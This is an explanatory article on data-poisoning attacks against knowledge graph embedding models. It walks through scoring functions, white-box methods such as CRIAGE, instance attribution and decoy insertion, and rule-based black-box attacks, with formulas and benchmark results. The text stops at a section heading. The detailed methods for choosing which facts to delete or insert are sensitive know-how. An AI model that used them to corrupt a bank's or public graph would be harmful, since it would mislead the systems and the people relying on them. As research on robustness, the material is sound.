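# Black-box adversarial attacks on knowledge graph embedding models

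## Knowledge graph embeddings and what a black-box attacker can do

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts written as (subject, relation, object) triples. Each triple links two entities by a named relation, as in (Albert Einstein, profession, scientist). Search engines, recommendation systems and question-answering software use these graphs, and banks use them to trace connections between customers, accounts and payments. The graphs are nearly always incomplete. In Freebase and DBpedia, two large general-purpose graphs, more than 66% of the entries for people lack a birthplace, according to figures cited in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers et al., 2017).

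Knowledge graph embedding (KGE) models fill such gaps. A KGE model learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each entity and relation. It combines the three vectors for any triple into a plausibility score, whether or not the graph already contains that triple. A higher score means that the model rates the fact as more likely to be true. The vectors are learned entirely from the training graph, so anyone who can change the graph can change the predictions. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model trained on it fail. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of data poisoning for KGE models, and it assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the victim model. A black-box attacker can edit the graph but cannot see the model's parameters.

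### How a model scores a triple

Training starts from random vectors. The graph holds only true facts, so the training software creates false ones by replacing the subject or object of a true triple with another entity. It then adjusts the vectors until the true triple scores higher than the altered one. This method assumes that a missing triple is false if the graph records another answer for the same entity and relation. *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022), a doctoral thesis on poisoning these models, discusses this assumption, usually called the local closed-world assumption. The assumption is sometimes wrong, since a person may have two professions and the graph may record only one.

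Models differ mainly in the scoring function. Write **s**, **r** and **o** for the vectors of subject, relation and object. TransE, from 2013, treats a relation as a displacement in space:

$$f(s,r,o) = -\lVert \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{o} \rVert$$

The model scores a fact by starting at the subject's point, moving by the relation's vector, and measuring the distance to the object. The score is the negative of that distance, so a perfect fit scores zero and everything else scores below zero. This takes little computation, but it is rigid. If a parent has two children, both facts can fit perfectly only if the children are at the same point.

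DistMult, which *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014) introduced, multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$f(s,r,o) = \sum_{i} s_i\, r_i\, o_i$$

Multiplication does not depend on order, so swapping the subject and object does not change a triple's DistMult score. For example, (Karl, owns, Account) and (Account, owns, Karl) must score the same. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this symmetry "clearly unrealistic", yet Bhardwaj notes that a well-tuned DistMult has matched the best models of its day.

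ComplEx repairs the defect with complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The formula comes from Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*:

$$f(s,r,o) = \mathrm{Re}\Big(\sum_{k} r_k\, s_k\, \bar{o}_k\Big)$$

The bar marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the sum. Because only the object is conjugated, swapping the subject and object can change the score. The score stays the same if the relation vector is purely real, which suits a symmetric relation like "is married to", and changes sign if the vector is purely imaginary, which suits a relation like "is older than". Trouillon and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly, and TransE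 did poorly, particularly on the antisymmetric one.

ConvE, the model of Dettmers and colleagues, replaces the simple product with a small neural network. It reshapes the subject and relation vectors into rectangular grids, stacks them, and slides learned filters over the result, as an image-recognition network does with pixels. It then flattens the filters' output, projects it to the length of an entity vector and takes the dot product with the object's vector. Applying the filters takes most of the computation, so ConvE does this only once for each pair of subject and relation and compares the output with all possible objects together.

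Training tends to shape these models' vectors so that they reproduce regularities in the graph, although none of the models stores a logical rule. Bhardwaj singles out three regularities that researchers have studied most: symmetry; inversion, where "owns" in one direction implies "is owned by" in the other; and composition, where two relations in sequence imply a third. An attacker can look for the same regularities in the graph without having the model.

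### Ranking the answers

Researchers usually test KGE models on link prediction. The model receives an incomplete triple such as (subject, relation, ?), scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and sorts the entities by score. The model is judged by the rank of the correct entity. A query may have several correct answers, so the standard procedure removes the others that appear in the data before computing this rank. Most evaluations also run the query in the other direction, (?, relation, object).

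Two figures summarise the ranks over a set of test triples $T$. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the rank, and Hits@1 is the share of correct answers in first place:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(t)} \qquad\quad \mathrm{Hits@1} = \frac{|\{t \in T : \mathrm{rank}(t) = 1\}|}{|T|}$$

Bhardwaj's running example can show how an attack moves them. A bank's graph contains the triple (Karl, deposits, Acc), where Acc is an account that connects Karl with a second person, Joe. The bank queries the model with (Karl, works_with, ?), and the correct answer is Joe. Suppose the model is TransE, with invented vectors of only two numbers (Dettmers and colleagues tried lengths of 100 and 200 for ConvE). Karl's vector is (1, 1) and the works_with vector is (2, 0), so the ideal answer is their sum, (3, 1). Joe's vector is (3, 1.5), half a unit away, and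 he ranks first.

Now suppose someone deletes (Karl, deposits, Acc) and the bank retrains the model. Without that triple constraining it, Karl's vector moves to (1, −0.5), and the ideal answer moves to (3, −0.5). Retraining would also shift the other vectors a little, but the table keeps them fixed.

| Candidate | Vector | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
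| Joe (correct) | (3, 1.5) | −0.50 | 1 | −2.00 | 4 |
| Ana | (4, 1) | −1.00 | 2 | −1.80 | 3 |
| Ben | (3, −0.6) | −1.60 | 3 | −0.10 | 1 |
| Cleo | (4.5, −0.5) | −2.12 | 4 | −1.50 | 2 |

For this query the reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.25. If the test set has three more queries, with unchanged ranks of 1, 2 and 5, MRR falls from 0.675 to about 0.49 and Hits@1 from 0.50 to 0.25. Most of the possible loss in MRR comes in the first few places. Pushing Joe from 4th to 100th would lower the query's reciprocal rank by only another 0.24, compared with 0.75 for the drop from 1st to 4th.

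### The two benchmark graphs

Experiments in this field rely heavily on two public datasets. WN18RR, which Dettmers and colleagues built from WordNet, has 40,943 entities, 11 relations and 93,003 triples. WordNet is a database of English in which the entities are word meanings and the relations are links such as "is a kind of". FB15k-237 comes from Freebase, a general encyclopedia in graph form assembled by volunteers, and has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Bhardwaj's copies are slightly smaller, with 86,835 and 272,115 training triples respectively.

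Both are cleaned-up versions of older sets, WN18 and FB15k, in which many test facts were inverses of training facts. For example, the training data had (o, hypernym, s) and the test data had (s, hyponym, o). Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple rule-based program could equal the best published models on both older sets by exploiting these inverses. An attacker could have exploited them just as easily by deleting the inverse of the target triple. Zhang and colleagues used the older sets in the first poisoning experiments, which is a reason to be careful when comparing their figures with later ones.

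Based on Bhardwaj's counts, an average entity appears in about 4 training triples in WN18RR and about 38 in FB15k-237, a much denser graph. Deleting one triple therefore removes roughly a quarter of the training data about a typical entity in WN18RR, but under 3% in FB15k-237. The same deletion should do more harm in WN18RR, unless the attacker finds one of the few triples that a prediction in FB15k-237 depends on.

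### The attack as a sequence

The attacker reads the graph, then either deletes a true triple from it (adversarial deletion) or inserts a false one (adversarial addition). Some attacks do both, replacing a true triple with a corrupted version. A trained KGE model makes predictions from stored vectors without consulting the graph, so an edit has no effect until the owner retrains the model on the changed data. For this reason, Bhardwaj excludes evasion attacks, which tamper with a model's input at prediction time and are common against image classifiers. Once the retrained model is running, the attacker, or the researcher in an experiment, can see where the correct answer now ranks.

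Choosing the triple is the hard part. In Bhardwaj's formulation, the attacker wants the altered graph $\hat{G}$ that solves

$$\hat{G} = \arg\max_{G' \in \Phi} A(G', \hat{\theta}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, G')$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of graphs within the attacker's reach, $A$ measures the damage, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the set of vectors that training produces from the altered graph. The optimisation is nested, so the attacker must train a whole model to learn what a single edit would do. Testing every deletion in FB15k-237 this way would take 272,115 training runs. Bhardwaj considers only triples that share an entity with the target. This makes deletions manageable, but for additions it still leaves about 3.4 million possible new triples with any given entity as subject (237 relations times 14,505 objects). Practical attacks therefore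 estimate the effect of an edit without retraining. For deletions, the attacker looks for an influential triple, meaning the one whose removal would most change the model's prediction for the target.

### Targets and budgets

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a true triple, such as (Karl, works_with, Joe), and tries to lower its rank, or picks a false one and tries to raise its rank. Zhang and colleagues allowed for both. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set without knowing which triples it contains. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, regard this as the more practical setting, because someone attacking a shop's recommendation system cannot know in advance which pairs of customer and product it will have to predict. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, in *When Confidence Turns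 Against You*, add that the success of a targeted attack depends strongly on which targets the experimenter chose.

Both points have merit, but they do not make targeted attacks unrealistic. The money launderer and the insurance fraudster in Bhardwaj's examples know exactly which link has to stay hidden, and they have no interest in making the model fail elsewhere because general failure would only draw attention.

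The budget is the number or share of triples that the attacker may change. Zhang and colleagues set it per target, Zhao and colleagues fix a total for the whole graph, and Memariani and colleagues use a percentage of the training triples (2%, 4% and 6% in the outline of their method). These budgets can differ greatly in size, since 2% of the training triples in FB15k-237 is about 5,400 edits, whereas a targeted attack may delete only one triple per target.

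### Who can edit the graph

All of this assumes that an outsider can change the training data, which is clearly true for some graphs. Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, accepts edits from the public and supplies data to search engines and voice assistants. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a vandal changed Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria in 2017, iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song. In July 2018 Siri told users that the comics writer Stan Lee, who was alive, had died. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traced the error to a false date of death that a user had added to Wikidata. A similar error occurred on 12 August 2026, when Google Search gave a date of death for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, apparently because of a vandalised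 Wikipedia page (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*).

These cases show that outsiders can put false facts into data that large companies rely on. None of them involved an embedding model. Siri passed on a stored value, whereas a poisoning attack works only if the edit is still there when someone copies the graph for training. The false entry on Stan Lee seems to have lasted less than a day.

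It is less clear whether a subtler edit would last longer. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to read, so software ranks them by how likely they are to be vandalism. With the system of Trokhymovych and colleagues, volunteers would have to check 29% of edits to catch 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% with the older system then in use. But the software learns from which edits the community reversed, so a plausible false triple that nobody reversed counts as a good edit in the training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues knew of this problem and had an experienced editor label a separate sample, on which their system still did well. It is unclear how well it would detect triples chosen to damage a KGE model.

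Adding facts may be easier for an attacker than deleting them. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) insert a few false triples into a knowledge graph to mislead language models that answer questions from it. They limit the attacker to insertions, arguing that many graphs, including Wikidata, require extra permissions to change or delete facts. The difference is probably smaller for Wikidata than this suggests, since the human edits that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected from it include removals and changes as well as insertions.

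Outsiders can also influence private graphs, though less easily. Companies extract many of these graphs automatically from web pages that outsiders write, and a bank's customers supply some of the facts about themselves.

### Three levels of access

Attackers who can edit the same graph may still know very different amounts about the model.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can compute |
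|---|---|---|
| White-box | The graph, and the victim's parameters, scoring function and loss | The exact effect on the target's score of moving any vector, and from it an estimate of the harm each edit would do |
| Score-query | The graph, and the victim's scores for triples of the attacker's choice | An ordering of facts by plausibility, and the change in a target's score after retraining |
| Data-only | The graph | Counts, neighbours, paths and logical rules, with the share of each rule's predictions that hold in the graph |

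White-box attackers can choose their edits using gradients, the rates at which a score changes as a vector moves. Score-query attackers see scores but not the formula that produces them, for instance through a public prediction service that returns a score with each answer. Data-only attackers have no contact with the victim model, but they can train a surrogate, or stand-in model, on the same graph and study that. They can see all of the surrogate's parameters, but the victim may use a different scoring function and may depend on different facts.

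Bhardwaj grants that black-box settings are more realistic but assumes white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. An attacker who knows everything also gives the worst case. Zhao and colleagues (2024) object that an attack fitted to one model, such as TransE, may fail on others and reveals more about that model than about the graph. An engineer who wants to know how badly a particular system could fail needs the worst case, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary Wikidata editor could do.

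The term "black-box" covers both of the weaker levels, sometimes within one paper. Memariani and colleagues define black-box attackers as those who have only the training graph. But their survey of black-box work includes an attack by Banerjee and colleagues in which a program learns which triples to insert or delete by observing changes in the target's score, which requires output from the victim model. Bhardwaj calls an attacker with limited knowledge "grey-box" and reserves "black-box" for one with none. Taken strictly, that definition would also exclude data-only attacks, because access to the training data counts as knowledge.

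The operator of a prediction service could stop score-query attackers from comparing facts across the graph by returning ranked answers without scores, but this would not affect attackers who work from the data alone.

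## White-box attacks used for comparison

An attacker with white-box access can read the trained victim model's vectors and calculate from them which triple matters most to a prediction. Black-box attacks are usually compared with white-box attacks that three research groups published between 2019 and 2021. Each group picks some test triples as targets, uses the trained victim model to score candidate edits near each target, makes the best-scoring edits, and retrains the model with the same settings. The attacks differ in the scoring formula and in how much of the model it requires.

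### Moving an entity's vector

Freebase has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types. A typical relation therefore appears in far more triples than a typical entity, and a handful of edits will hardly change its vector. For this reason the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues aims at one of the target's two entities, say the subject. The gradient of the target's score with respect to the subject's vector gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the most harmful shift is the opposite one:

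$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^* = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(s,r,o)}{\partial \mathbf{s}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The attacker cannot write the shifted vector into the model, and has to find a triple whose removal would let training push the vector that way. Each existing triple about the subject, $(s, r_i, o_i)$, gets a benefit score:

$$\eta^-(s,r_i,o_i) = f(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{o}_i) - \lambda\, f(\mathbf{s}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^*,\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{o}_i)$$

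The first term is the triple's current plausibility. Zhang and colleagues reason that a highly plausible triple strongly influenced the subject's vector. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the triple's plausibility after the harmful shift. A triple that would still be plausible after the shift does not hinder it, so the attacker has no reason to delete it. The best deletion is a triple that fits well now and would fit badly afterwards. For additions, the signs reverse. The best false triple fits badly now and would fit well after the shift, so training on it moves the vector in the harmful direction. Because there are millions of possible additions, the attack can score a random sample of them.

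All of this requires the scoring function, its derivative and the vectors, but no retraining. Choosing the deletions took 0.13 seconds per target on a laptop. With one deletion per target on WN18, the MRR of TransE over 100 targets fell from 0.39 to 0.11, while random deletions near the target left it at 0.36. On the denser FB15k, four deletions per target lowered the MRR only from 0.26 to 0.19. Additions did less harm, with six per target on WN18 lowering the MRR of TransE to 0.21.

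An owner who checks the facts about Karl and Joe might notice a direct attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed an indirect attack, which edits facts about entities some steps away and relies on retraining to carry the effect back to the target. It works outward from the target, calculating how each entity on the path should shift to best move the one before it. It then scores edits at the far end with the same formulas as the direct attack, but subtracts a penalty for paths through well-connected entities, because their many other facts hold their vectors in place. Much of the effect is lost along the path. On WN18, five indirect deletions per target lowered TransE's performance only from 0.39 to 0.35.

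### Estimating the change in a score

The direct attack ranks triples without estimating how far a deletion would move the vector. CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits) is based on that estimate. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE both as an attack and as a way to explain predictions. It considers only triples with the same object as the target, and assumes that deleting one of them changes only that object's vector.

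When training ends, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is at a low point, so its slope with respect to the object's vector is zero. Without one of the triples, the slope at the old vector would no longer be zero. CRIAGE treats the slope as a straight line near that point, which is a first-order Taylor approximation, and solves for the vector at which it returns to zero. The distance between the old vector and the new one gives the estimated change in the target's score:

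$$\Delta f \approx -\,\mathbf{z}\,(1-\varphi)\Big(H_o + \varphi(1-\varphi)\,\mathbf{z}'^{\top}\mathbf{z}'\Big)^{-1}\mathbf{z}'^{\top}$$

In this formula, **z** is the vector that the model builds from the target's subject and relation (in DistMult, their entry-by-entry product), **z′** is the corresponding vector for the candidate triple, and $\varphi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the candidate. The matrix $H_o$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the object's vector, and measures how sharply the training loss rises as that vector moves away from its trained value. The estimated effect of deleting the candidate is therefore large if **z′** points in roughly the same direction as **z** and the loss rises only slowly as the object's vector moves. The factor $1-\varphi$ shrinks the estimate for triples whose probability is already close to 1.

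Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimate on two graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104), which were small enough that they could delete each neighbouring triple in turn and retrain the model. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the candidates was 0.94 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking the same triples by plausibility alone gave a correlation of about zero, so a triple's plausibility is almost useless for predicting its influence. The test covered only ten targets per graph and used vectors of ten numbers.

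To choose an addition, CRIAGE treats **z′** as a free vector and follows the gradient to the value that would damage the target most. This avoids checking every candidate, of which each target has about 4.5 million in YAGO3-10, a benchmark graph with 123,170 entities and 37 relations. The optimized vector does not correspond to any particular fact, so a decoder, a small neural network trained to undo the model's combining step, turns it back into a subject and a relation. On test triples, the decoder recovered the right pair in 89.5% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the model and graph.

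The attack was most effective on 100 targets that the victim model had predicted correctly by the narrowest margins. Adding one false triple per target cut DistMult's Hits@1 on YAGO3-10 from 100% to 49.3%, while adding a random false triple cut it to 87.6%. Over the whole test set, Hits@1 fell from 37% to 26.9%. These figures come from a version that chooses, for each target, between lowering the true answer's score and raising the runner-up's. In every test, only raising the runner-up's score reduced Hits@1 more than only lowering the true answer's. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that the graph contains no evidence for a false fact, so its score is easier to change.

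Many of the added triples are easy to recognize as false. To degrade the prediction of (Princess Henriette, hasChild, Violante Bavaria), the attack inserted (Al Jazira Club, playsFor, Violante Bavaria), in which a football club plays for a person. A check that each relation links the right types of entity would have rejected it.

CRIAGE is also tied to particular models. Pezeshkpour and colleagues built and tested it for DistMult and ConvE. They suggest that it suits other models that multiply vectors, such as ComplEx, and derive a version for TransE in an appendix, but they tested neither. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) used the published code as a baseline in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, but could not apply it to ComplEx or TransE. On ConvE, the calculation failed because the matrix had no inverse. The formula also assumes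 a binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each triple as a separate yes-or-no question.

### Comparing triples with the target

Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any KGE model, so they borrowed instance attribution from research on explaining neural networks. Instance attribution techniques trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it, and an attacker can then delete the most influential one. The researchers tested three families of these techniques with full access to the victim model. They allowed one edit per target, always to a triple that shares an entity with the target.

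The simplest family, instance similarity, assumes that a triple which looks like the target to the model probably influenced it. To compare triples the attacker needs a vector for each, and a scoring function supplies one if it stops before its last step. In DistMult the last step is adding up the products, and without it the result is a triple vector:

$$\mathbf{v}(s,r,o) = (s_1 r_1 o_1,\; s_2 r_2 o_2,\; \dots)$$

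For TransE, the triple vector is $-(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{o})$, before the model takes its length. The attacker can then compare the target with each candidate by dot product, Euclidean distance (smaller means more similar) or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them.

The target is again (Karl, works_with, Joe), this time in DistMult with invented two-number vectors. Karl is (2, 1), works_with is (1, 1) and Joe is (2, 1), so the target's triple vector is (4, 1). The attacker may delete one of two facts about Karl.

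| Candidate deletion | Relation vector | Object vector | Triple vector | Cosine | Dot product | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Karl, deposits, Acc) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | 0.997 | 26 | 2.2 |
| (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) | (1, 3) | (2, 4) | (4, 12) | 0.54 | 28 | 11.0 |

For the deposit, the cosine is (4×6 + 1×2) / (√17 × √40) = 26 / 26.08, or 0.997. The two vectors point in almost the same direction, and the attacker deletes the deposit. Euclidean distance leads to the same choice. The dot product is higher for the country, at 28 against 26, but only because its triple vector is twice as long.

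The direct attack makes the same mistake here. The gradient of the target's score with respect to Karl's vector is (2, 1), so a step of 0.5 moves Karl from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5). The deposit's score falls from 8 to 4 and the country's from 16 to 8. With $\lambda = 1$ the benefits are 4 and 8, so the attack deletes the country. This happens because DistMult's score is linear in the subject's vector, so with $\lambda = 1$ the benefit score is a dot product, with no correction for length.

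The experiments fit this account. On WN18RR, for targets that DistMult had ranked first, deleting one triple per target lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.25 when the triple was chosen by cosine similarity. The MRR fell only to 0.89 with the dot product and 0.88 with the direct attack, no better than the 0.87 from deleting a random neighbouring triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the direct attack suits additive models such as TransE, where it worked well, because it relies on a difference between two scores. However, Zhang and colleagues had used it on WN18 to lower the MRR of RESCAL, the multiplicative model that DistMult is based on, from 0.41 to 0.02. The later experiments used a different graph and, because no public code existed, a rewritten version of the attack. Either change could explain the gap.

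DistMult ignores order, so a target (s, r, o) and its mirror image (o, r, s) have identical triple vectors and a cosine similarity of exactly 1. If the mirror image is in the training graph, no other triple can score higher. The same holds in ComplEx for any relation with a purely real vector. This matters a great deal on WN18RR. Bhardwaj lists the ComplEx targets in that graph that lost the most places under each of seven attribution methods, and in all seven cases the deleted triple was the target's mirror image. One target linked "departed", meaning a dead person, to the verb "snuff it". Deleting the reverse link pushed the correct answer down by about 40,000 places, in a graph of 40,559 entities. An attacker can find a mirror image without access to the model, but deleting it is not always enough. A link between "love" and "passion" kept its rank after losing its mirror image, because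 WordNet has several senses of each word and links them to one another.

Gradient similarity compares how training on each triple would change the model. For each triple, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to all the model's parameters. If a candidate's gradient resembles the target's, training on either triple would change the parameters in a similar way, so removing the candidate should weaken the model's prediction of the target. The same three similarity measures apply.

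Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, add the resistance of the rest of the data. With $g(t)$ and $g(x)$ for the gradients of the target $t$ and the candidate $x$, the influence of $x$ is

$$\phi_{\text{IF}}(t,x) = g(t)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u \in G} \nabla^2_\theta L(u,\hat\theta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over all $n$ training triples. Multiplying $g(x)$ by its inverse estimates how far one triple would move the parameters, given everything else the model has to fit. The product of this estimate with $g(t)$ gives the estimated effect on the target. CRIAGE applies the same idea to a single entity's vector, whereas this calculation covers every parameter. A DistMult model with 200 numbers for each entity in WN18RR has over 8 million parameters, so the full matrix would have about 66 trillion entries.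 Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid building it by estimating the product $H^{-1}g(t)$ from samples of the training data, once per target. They also add a damping term, without which the inverse might not exist.

More computation generally did little to strengthen the attacks. For 100 DistMult targets on WN18RR, influence functions took 79 minutes and cut the MRR to 0.28. Gradient cosine reached 0.29 in under ten seconds, and plain cosine similarity reached 0.25 in less than a tenth of a second. ConvE was the exception, with gradient similarity cutting the MRR to as little as 0.17 while instance similarity did no better than random deletion, probably because ConvE's triple vectors come out of several layers of a neural network. The results for TransE on WN18RR deserve less weight because they rest on only 15 test triples, the only ones the model had ranked first. On FB15k-237, the best attack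 reduced DistMult's MRR to 0.56, but deleting random triples from anywhere in the graph already reduced it to 0.68, so most of the fall did not depend on which triple the attacker chose.

Dropping the Hessian had looked much worse in earlier tests on tiny graphs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that without it, the influence function's correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.99 to 0.12 on Nations, though only to 0.77 on Kinship. The two findings are compatible because the correlation measures the order of all the candidates, while an attacker limited to one change needs only the top of the ranking to be right.

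Bhardwaj also tried Gradient Rollback, an explanation method that records how much each triple changes the parameters during training. It did about as well as random deletion, probably because the record is the same for every target.

To make an addition, the attacker starts from the influential triple and replaces one of its entities. If (Karl, deposits, Acc) is the most influential triple for the target, the attacker keeps Karl and the relation, finds the entity whose vector is least similar to that of Acc, and inserts, for instance, (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean). Dissimilarity is measured by cosine for the multiplicative models and by Euclidean distance for TransE. The attacker therefore searches one list of entities instead of millions of triples. The false deposit should weaken the influence of the true one, but the true one remains in the graph, so the damage is much smaller than from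 a deletion. On WN18RR, one addition per target left DistMult at 0.89, compared with 0.25 after one deletion. Against TransE on the same graph, the additions were no better than random ones near the target. Most of those targets involved hierarchical relations such as "has part", and a false triple with the same relation still left the entity in a hierarchy that TransE could use.

### Raising a rival fact

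A target also loses its place if another answer overtakes it. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, build their additions on this. They choose a decoy, a false triple that competes with the target, such as (Karl, works_with, Alice), and try to raise its score. Inserting the decoy itself would not work in their tests, because the standard evaluation ignores rival answers that are already in the data. The attacker instead inserts triples from which the model will infer the decoy, using one of three patterns:

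- Symmetry: add (Alice, works_with, Karl).
- Inversion: add a triple from Alice to Karl with the relation that reverses works_with.
- Composition: add two triples that lead from Karl to Alice, such as (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Acc_clean, owned_by, Alice).

Each target gets one decoy for its object and one for its subject, so the symmetry and inversion attacks add two triples per target and the composition attack adds four.

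For inversion and composition, the attacker must first use the relation vectors to identify which relations to use. In a multiplicative model, the attacker treats two relations as inverses if the entry-by-entry product of their vectors is close to 1 in every entry, and as composing into a third relation if the product is close to the third's vector. For TransE, the attacker uses sums instead of products, and the vectors of inverse relations add up to roughly zero.

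The next step is to choose the decoy entity, for which Bhardwaj and colleagues compare three methods. One takes the answer that the model ranks just below the target. Another takes the entity whose vector has the greatest cosine distance from that of the correct answer. The third looks for the decoy that most clearly breaks the pattern. It converts scores into probabilities and, for symmetry, calculates

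$$\phi = p(o',r,s)\,p(s,r,o') - p(o',r,s) + 1$$

where $o'$ is the decoy entity. The value is lowest when the model believes the reversed triple but doubts the decoy, which leaves the most room for improvement. In DistMult the two probabilities are always equal, so the formula becomes $p^2 - p + 1$ and is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The attack then picks a decoy about which the model is undecided. Composition needs one more step, a search for the linking entity. Bhardwaj and colleagues take the entity that gives the composition version of this formula its highest value, reasoning that the pattern then holds best for the decoy. With the decoy fixed, however, the value is highest when the model finds the two added triples least plausible together.

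Bhardwaj and colleagues assume full white-box access for every version of their attack, but none uses gradients, the loss or a Hessian, and some use very little of the model.

| Pattern | To choose the relations | To choose the decoy | To choose the linking entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Nothing | Scores, ranks or entity vectors | Not needed |
| Inversion | Relation vectors and the type of model | Scores, ranks or entity vectors | Not needed |
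| Composition | Relation vectors and the type of model | Ranks, entity vectors, or scores together with entity vectors | Scores |

Symmetry was the most effective pattern on both benchmark graphs. On WN18RR, with targets that the victim had ranked in the top ten, it lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.90 to 0.57, while the best inversion attack lowered it only to 0.83 and the best composition attack to 0.85. Symmetry works against DistMult because training on the decoy's mirror image amounts to training on the decoy. Inversion was unlikely to work on these graphs because their makers had removed inverse relations. On the older WN18, which still has them, inversion was the best attack against ComplEx, lowering the MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. Composition backfired against TransE on WN18RR, raising the targets' MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53. The decoys' ranks improved too, and Bhardwaj and colleagues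 think that the added paths helped TransE with both true and false facts.

The symmetry attack is nearly as effective without any vectors, so an attacker who can query the model's scores could still use it. On WN18RR, choosing decoys by scores or ranks alone came within 0.04 of the best MRR for every model, and for ComplEx and ConvE it matched or beat choosing them by entity vectors.

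## Choosing the fact to attack with logical rules

An attacker who knows that a relation is symmetric can delete the reverse of a target triple without seeing the model. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) extended this idea to any regularity that can be written as a short logical rule. The attack learns rules from the graph, finds the most reliable rule that leads to the target triple, and deletes a fact on which the rule depends. It uses only the training graph, yet it did about as much damage as the white-box attacks. Betz and colleagues knew of no earlier black-box attack on KGE models.

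### Learning rules from paths

A rule has a body, which sets out conditions, and a head, which gives the conclusion. By convention the head comes first:

(X, speaks, Y) ← (X, lives_in, A), (A, has_language, Y)

X, Y and A are variables that can stand for any entity. The rule means that people speak the language of the country they live in. This is often but not always true, so each rule needs a measure of its reliability.

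Betz and colleagues learned their rules with AnyBURL (Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning), a program from their own group at the University of Mannheim. In a later tutorial, *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, the same three researchers describe how it works. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It samples a path. Starting from the triple (Ed, speaks, Dutch), it might walk from Ed to the Netherlands, where he lives, and from there to Dutch, the country's language.
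2. It writes the path as a rule about those particular entities: (Ed, speaks, Dutch) ← (Ed, lives_in, Netherlands), (Netherlands, has_language, Dutch). This rule is useless for prediction, since the graph already contains its conclusion.
3. It generalises the rule by replacing entities with variables. Replacing all three entities gives the rule about speakers above.
4. It estimates the new rule's confidence and keeps the rule if the confidence is high enough.

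A random walk seldom returns to where it started, so on the last step the program looks for a triple that closes the loop. It can also derive rules about specific entities from paths that stay open. For example, the facts that Lisa lives in London and speaks English can yield the rule (X, speaks, English) ← (X, lives_in, London).

Rule confidence is the share of a rule's predictions that are correct in the graph:

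$$\mathrm{conf}(\varphi) = \frac{\text{number of predictions of } \varphi \text{ found in the graph}}{\text{number of all predictions of } \varphi}$$

The University of Mannheim's *AnyBURL* page gives an example from WN18RR, where the relation verb_group links verbs of similar meaning. The rule (X, verb_group, Y) ← (Y, verb_group, X) made 572 predictions, and 533 of them were in the training graph, so its confidence is 533/572, or 0.93. The other 39 count against the rule, though some may be true facts that are missing from the training graph. Every target in these experiments is such a fact, because targets come from the test set. AnyBURL counts a prediction once, even if several paths lead to it.

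Exact counts take too long to compute for longer rules on large graphs, so the current version of AnyBURL estimates them. By default, it collects up to 1,000 different pairs of entities that satisfy the body and checks how many also satisfy the head. Its search for rules is also incomplete, and a longer run finds more. Two runs on the same graph can therefore produce slightly different rules and confidences, which could change the attacker's choice when two rules are nearly tied.

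### Three forms of rule

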